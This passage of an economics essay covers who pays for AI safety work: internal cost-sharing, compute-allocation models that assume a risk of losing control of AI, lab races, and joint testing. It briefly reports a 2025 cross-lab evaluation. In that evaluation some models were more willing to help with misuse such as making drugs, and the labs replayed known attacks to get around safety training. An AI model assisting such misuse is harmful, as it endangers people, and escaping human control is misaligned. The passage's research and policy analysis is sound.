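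The lab now buys the suite but collects only $3m of the $7m. If the suite were worth $8m to each team, the lab would collect nothing. Separate companies would have to find a way to cover the shortfall, but within one lab, head office can pay it. If head office later recovered the money through charges based on the teams' reports, the teams would again have a reason to lie.

Teams can still cheat this method by colluding. If Mid and Large both claim to value the suite at $7m, no team pays anything. Teams could also get the lab to buy a suite that isn't worth its price. A lab would therefore have to choose between a method that resists collusion but may reject a useful suite, and one that accepts every useful suite but costs head office money and is open to collusion.

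Neither method can correct a manager's priorities. If a manager's bonus depends on releasing a model by June, a test that might delay the release could have negative value for that manager. The methods would reveal this preference accurately, but the lab would still make a bad decision. The lab would do better to change the bonus or make the test compulsory.

These methods also assume that the value of a service to one participant doesn't depend on what the others receive. That is false when one model's failure can ruin the whole company, because testing one model line is then worth more if the lab tests the others too. A manager asked to put a single value on testing one line couldn't give a correct answer without knowing how the lab would test the others.

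### Benefits to people outside the lab

Now suppose the new suite would also prevent $5m of harm to people outside the lab. Its total benefit is then $14m, of which the lab gets $9m. At a price of $7m, a well-run lab would buy the suite anyway. At $10m, the total benefit would exceed the cost by $4m, but the lab would lose $1m by buying the suite, so a well-run lab would decline even if its teams reported honestly.

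The lab may also buy a suite that is too small. If each additional test is worth $30,000 to outsiders, the right number of tests in the earlier example rises from 30 to 40, but a lab that counts only its own benefits would stop at 30.

Internal charges can't correct this, because outsiders have no budget in the lab and nobody asks them what the tests are worth. Head office could estimate the benefit to outsiders and pay that amount itself. If the tests cost $10m, head office would pay $5m and the teams would pay the other $5m for something worth $9m to them. But the lab as a whole would still be $1m worse off, and a competitor that ignored outsiders would avoid that loss.

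## Who pays when more safety work is done?

Extra safety work uses money and chips that a lab could have used for something else. The lab may serve its customers less, develop new models more slowly or accept lower profits. Part of the cost can also fall on other labs or on taxpayers. Several researchers modeled these choices in 2026.

### Compute from customers or from capability research

Gan imagines a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months. At this split, the lab takes 18 months to get from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During that time, people might permanently lose control of the AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers this risk at every later stage.

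More compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service until new models arrive, but those models arrive on schedule. If it comes from research, customers keep their share of compute but wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. Customers lose services either way, so Gan can compare the two sources by how much service is lost. Gan's model has no prices, so it doesn't show who would pay in dollars.

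Slowing research also affects risk directly. It gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each more dangerous model arrives, but it also exposes the lab to each model's danger for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so taking compute from research reduces risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. Whether research is also the cheaper source of compute depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use afterwards.

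| One percentage point of compute moved into safety | Cut in hazard | Services lost | Cut per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Taken from research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Taken from research, if customers can later use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe summed over the whole period, and services are measured in the model's own units. Taking compute for safety work from customers sacrifices less than taking it from research if customers can use all the compute freed when the research ends, because delaying the research then deprives them of a lot of services. If they can use none of that compute, they lose little from the delay, and it is better to take the compute from research.

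Gan assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. If customers' share rises from i to j when the research ends, the value of their services rises by √(j ÷ i) − 1. Research is the cheaper source when

√(j ÷ i) − 1 < 0.34

Customers have 35.2% of compute at the point where Gan makes the comparison, so the two sources cost the same when j is 63.5%. Customers' share rises to 95%, well above this threshold, if they can use all the freed compute, but is 45%, well below it, if they can't use more than before.

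The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the square root of compute. If value grew with the fourth root instead, the threshold would be 240%, which no share can reach, so taking compute from research would always lose less value than taking it from customers. If value grew with compute to the power of three quarters, the threshold would be 42.9%, and taking compute from customers would lose less value in both cases.

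The best source of compute for more safety work also depends on how much already goes to research. If research gets more than 64% of a lab's compute, taking it from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that such a lab should take the compute from research. But not all of that spending was on research, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64%.

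### How much risk the extra compute removes

Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, safety's share of compute can rise from 5% to 14.8%, while customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

Using the same service budget earlier cuts the probability to 51%. The lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually returns to 5% by halfway through the capability gain. Early safety knowledge protects against almost all of the later risk. It also takes little compute, because 1% of the lab's compute at the start is an eighth of what 1% will be after 18 months. With this timing, letting the lab cut capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

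None of these probabilities is an estimate of the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%, which is another judgement from the same example. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the best timing cuts it to 14%, and the 63.5% threshold doesn't change.

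A more important assumption is that the danger ends when the lab finishes its final model. In a version where the danger of that model fades only as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe stays above 99% even with the extra safety research.

The results are also hard to apply to a real lab's testing costs. Gan measures safety work by how much it reduces the hazard, so a lab would first have to estimate how much risk a new test suite removes. A suite that finds a danger reduces risk only if the lab then acts on what it found.

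### Why capability spillover matters more than productivity

A regulator might have to set the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan compared 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes models more capable. In the ten where it doesn't make models more capable, a fixed rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed rule a fully informed regulator could have chosen. In the other three, the gap was as large as 5.9 points.

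The difference comes from how much customers lose under a rule. If safety research turns out to be unproductive, a given split of compute removes less risk, but customers lose the same services as before. The same rules therefore remain open to the regulator, and their ranking barely changes. If safety research also speeds up capability, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less, so the regulator could have required more safety work. In one such case, the probability of catastrophe was 58.7% under the fixed rule and would have been 53.2% under an informed choice.

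In this model, finding out which safety projects also improve capability is more valuable than finding out how productive safety research is. Auditors would have to make that distinction anyway to check how a lab divides its compute, though Dean and Larsen and others found it very hard to draw. A regulator whose main aim was to slow AI development might want to restrict work with spillover, whereas Gan's regulator uses the time it saves to increase safety.

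### One provider and several competing clients

Gan's lab has no profits to protect and no clients to bargain with. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses. They could be travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training, including red-teaming to collect data for it. They make their decisions in this order:

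1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on extra safety training of its own.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, in competition with one another.

The provider loses nothing directly when a chatbot makes a mistake. It benefits from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model, and by the time they negotiate the fee, it has already paid for the safety work. Suppose an investment costs $8m and is worth $3m to each of four agencies. The total benefit is $12m, so the investment is worth making. But if the provider can recover only half of that benefit through fees, it gets back $6m and loses $2m, so it doesn't invest. The agencies would gain by covering the loss together, but each negotiates separately.

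More clients can solve this problem, because one investment makes the model safer for all of them. With eight such agencies, the provider would collect $12m and make the investment. Tsoy finds that with enough clients, the provider may invest so much that the clients do no safety training of their own. Charging by the token instead of a fixed subscription makes each sale more expensive for the agencies, so they use the model less and the provider invests less in safety.

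The agencies themselves tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in costs is worth more to one agency than to the whole industry by a factor of

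(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With four agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 2, so half of what an agency gains comes at its rivals' expense.

With the same numbers, the agencies still spend less than would be best for the companies and their customers combined. Even this wider measure leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to customers.

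Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The accidents Tsoy models are small errors, such as offensive replies or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data and whose cost is borne by the business using the AI model. A disaster that ruins every company and harms people who never used AI has neither property. Tsoy's results could therefore apply to much of the invented lab's basic suite, but not to the $30m of specialist tests for dangerous capabilities.

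### When labs race each other

Competition between labs may reduce safety even if competition between their clients improves it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

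The two models reach different results because safety affects competition differently in each. A travel agency loses customers when its own chatbot fails, so safety helps it compete. A lab that slows down to improve safety may lose the race, and a catastrophe caused by a faster rival would still hurt it.

Labs may even race for something they would be better off without. Suppose four labs are racing, and each has a 15% chance of safely winning a prize worth 100. The remaining 40% is the chance of a disaster in which every lab loses 100. Each lab can expect to lose 25 by racing (15 − 40). If dropping out would lower the chance of disaster only to 36%, a lab that dropped out could expect to lose 36, so each lab keeps racing. All four would be better off if none of them raced. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three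 authors work. Bueno de Mesquita adds in the article that this could explain why some AI companies ask for industry-wide rules.

This also complicates the idea of subsidising labs. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the market is small enough for AGI to be worth building, the extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms put some of them into safety. In larger markets, they increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public competitor, or a firm's credible commitment to go slower, improves the outcome in some cases.

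The effect of one lab holding back is less clear. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same assumed hazards for three competing labs. When one slows down, the others slow down too, but by less. In this model, the labs race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If the labs kept racing but each had to put 25% of its compute into safety, the chance would still be 53.6%.

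Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that the audits could reduce risk by encouraging more safety work, but that each lab would still gain as much as before from developing AI faster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms choose only once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) watch their rivals and respond. According to Gan, labs in that second model will not race forever if the risk is high enough, but a slower pace is harder to sustain when labs can hide what their AI models can do.

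*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early to be first, or too late because they wait to learn from a rival's release. A firm that waits leaves its rival to pay for finding the problems. Teams inside one lab can have the same reason to wait for another team to build a test, but their management can order one of them to go first, and separate labs have no shared management to do this.

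### When labs share their tests

Labs could also save money by building tests together. Unlike a model team, which can't leave its own lab's testing programme, a lab can leave a joint one, so the cost of testing alone becomes a practical limit on what it will pay.

Suppose three labs share a test suite that costs $12m a year and divide the bill by revenue. The largest lab earns 60% of the revenue, so it pays $7.2m, but it could build everything it needs for $6m. It leaves and saves $1.2m. The other two labs must then spend $11m on their own suite, up from $4.8m, and the three labs together spend $17m instead of $12m. Charging the largest lab $5.5m would have kept it in the programme, and the other two would have paid $6.5m between them instead of $11m.

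The limit is lower still if the suite is public. A lab that can download the others' tests for free has no reason to help pay for building them, however small its share of the cost. Some labs give tools away anyway. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the company's Petri as open-source software in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Other labs that use Petri pay only to run it.

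In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried sharing safety evaluation without a common budget. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results at the same time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run (OpenAI, 2025).

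The Claude models did well when a user tried to make them break instructions from the company deploying them. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to other attempts to get around their safety training. On questions meant to test whether they make up facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while the other three were more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

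The exchange was a kind of barter. Both labs had already built their tests, so the main new work was running them and studying the results. But a test can be less useful on another lab's models. In one of its tests, OpenAI tested Claude by replaying attacks that people had found while working on particular models. Claude could have done well and still had weaknesses that people attacking it directly would have found. OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons partly for this reason.

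Anthropic's tests also covered situations, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI would have missed by reusing its usual tests. Two labs are less likely to share a hidden fault in their test environments than two teams at one lab. OpenAI thought that more shared software and standards would make exchanges between labs easier, and that public bodies such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, were well placed to help.

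### The antitrust problem

Competition law may discourage labs from cooperating further on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation. Regulators might object if labs agreed to restrict output, fixed prices, divided up markets or exchanged sensitive business information. An agreement to pause development after an alarming test result could look like a restriction on output. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation they would allow.

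How labs divide a joint testing bill could affect this risk. Dividing it by revenue or planned use would require figures that competitors normally keep from each other. The labs could give these figures to an outside accountant, or they could split the cost of each test equally among the labs that use it. An equal split requires no sales figures, although the list of tests could still reveal something about a lab's unreleased models.

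Labs already have an intermediary in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs an information-sharing arrangement and a fund for independent safety research. Felstead thinks labs could do more together directly, for example by pooling compute for safety tests, which would help smaller labs. He proposes new legislation and official guidance to protect such projects from antitrust cases without exempting labs from competition law in general.

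### Testing at public expense

Even when labs cooperate, outsiders benefit from testing without paying for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies this argument to the companies that make tests. A private producer invests too little in better tests because it receives only part of their benefit. If a new test question is worth $100,000 to society and its producer can capture 30% of that, the producer will write it only if it costs less than $30,000.

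The gap may grow as AI improves. Easy questions no longer distinguish between the best models, and only a few experts can write questions that do, so Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of a useful question to rise faster and faster. If that cost rises from $20,000 to $50,000 in the example, the producer stops making questions, even though each is still worth twice its cost. They recommend lasting public or quasi-public investment, with procedures published but questions kept secret, since models may learn published questions during training.

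The proof assumes that producers capture only part of the benefit. This assumption is plausible for safety tests because they protect outsiders, but it doesn't establish how large the shortfall is or how much a government should spend.

When a public institute such as AISI tests a model, taxpayers fund the institute's staff and the tests it builds. The lab pays for the engineers who set up access and answer questions, and possibly for the computing. If an institute spends $10m testing models from three labs, and each lab spends $1m helping it, taxpayers pay $10m of the $13m total and the labs pay $3m.

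Some of the $10m may not buy additional testing. If each lab drops $2m of similar tests, $6m of the public money only replaces private spending. In Tsoy's model, client businesses similarly reduce their own safety training when the provider does more, although the total never falls. A government might still want to replace the labs' tests, because an institute has less reason than a lab to overlook a bad result.

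The government could instead recover the money from the labs. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) suggests that governments could make AI companies pay for the regulatory services needed to show that a model is safe. In the example, a levy would raise the labs' share from $3m to the full $13m. Labs might pass some of the levy on to customers, especially if the government charged it per token, because each use of a model would cost the lab more. A fixed levy would more likely come out of profits. Tsoy also considers audits and fines, which need little public money but reduce companies' profits, and subsidies, which need more public money but could be partly funded by taxes on the same companies.

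An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a lab, with access to its staff and unreleased models. If the lab pays the evaluator, the fee is another shared cost to divide among its model lines, and the lab might be able to replace someone whose findings it dislikes. If a government or charity pays, the lab has less influence over the evaluator but still has to provide computing, security and staff time. Labs could also pay a compulsory fee to a public body that chooses the evaluators. They couldn't avoid that fee by leaving the arrangement, so a lab charged more than its stand-alone cost would have to complain to the public body, just as a model team has to complain to head office.
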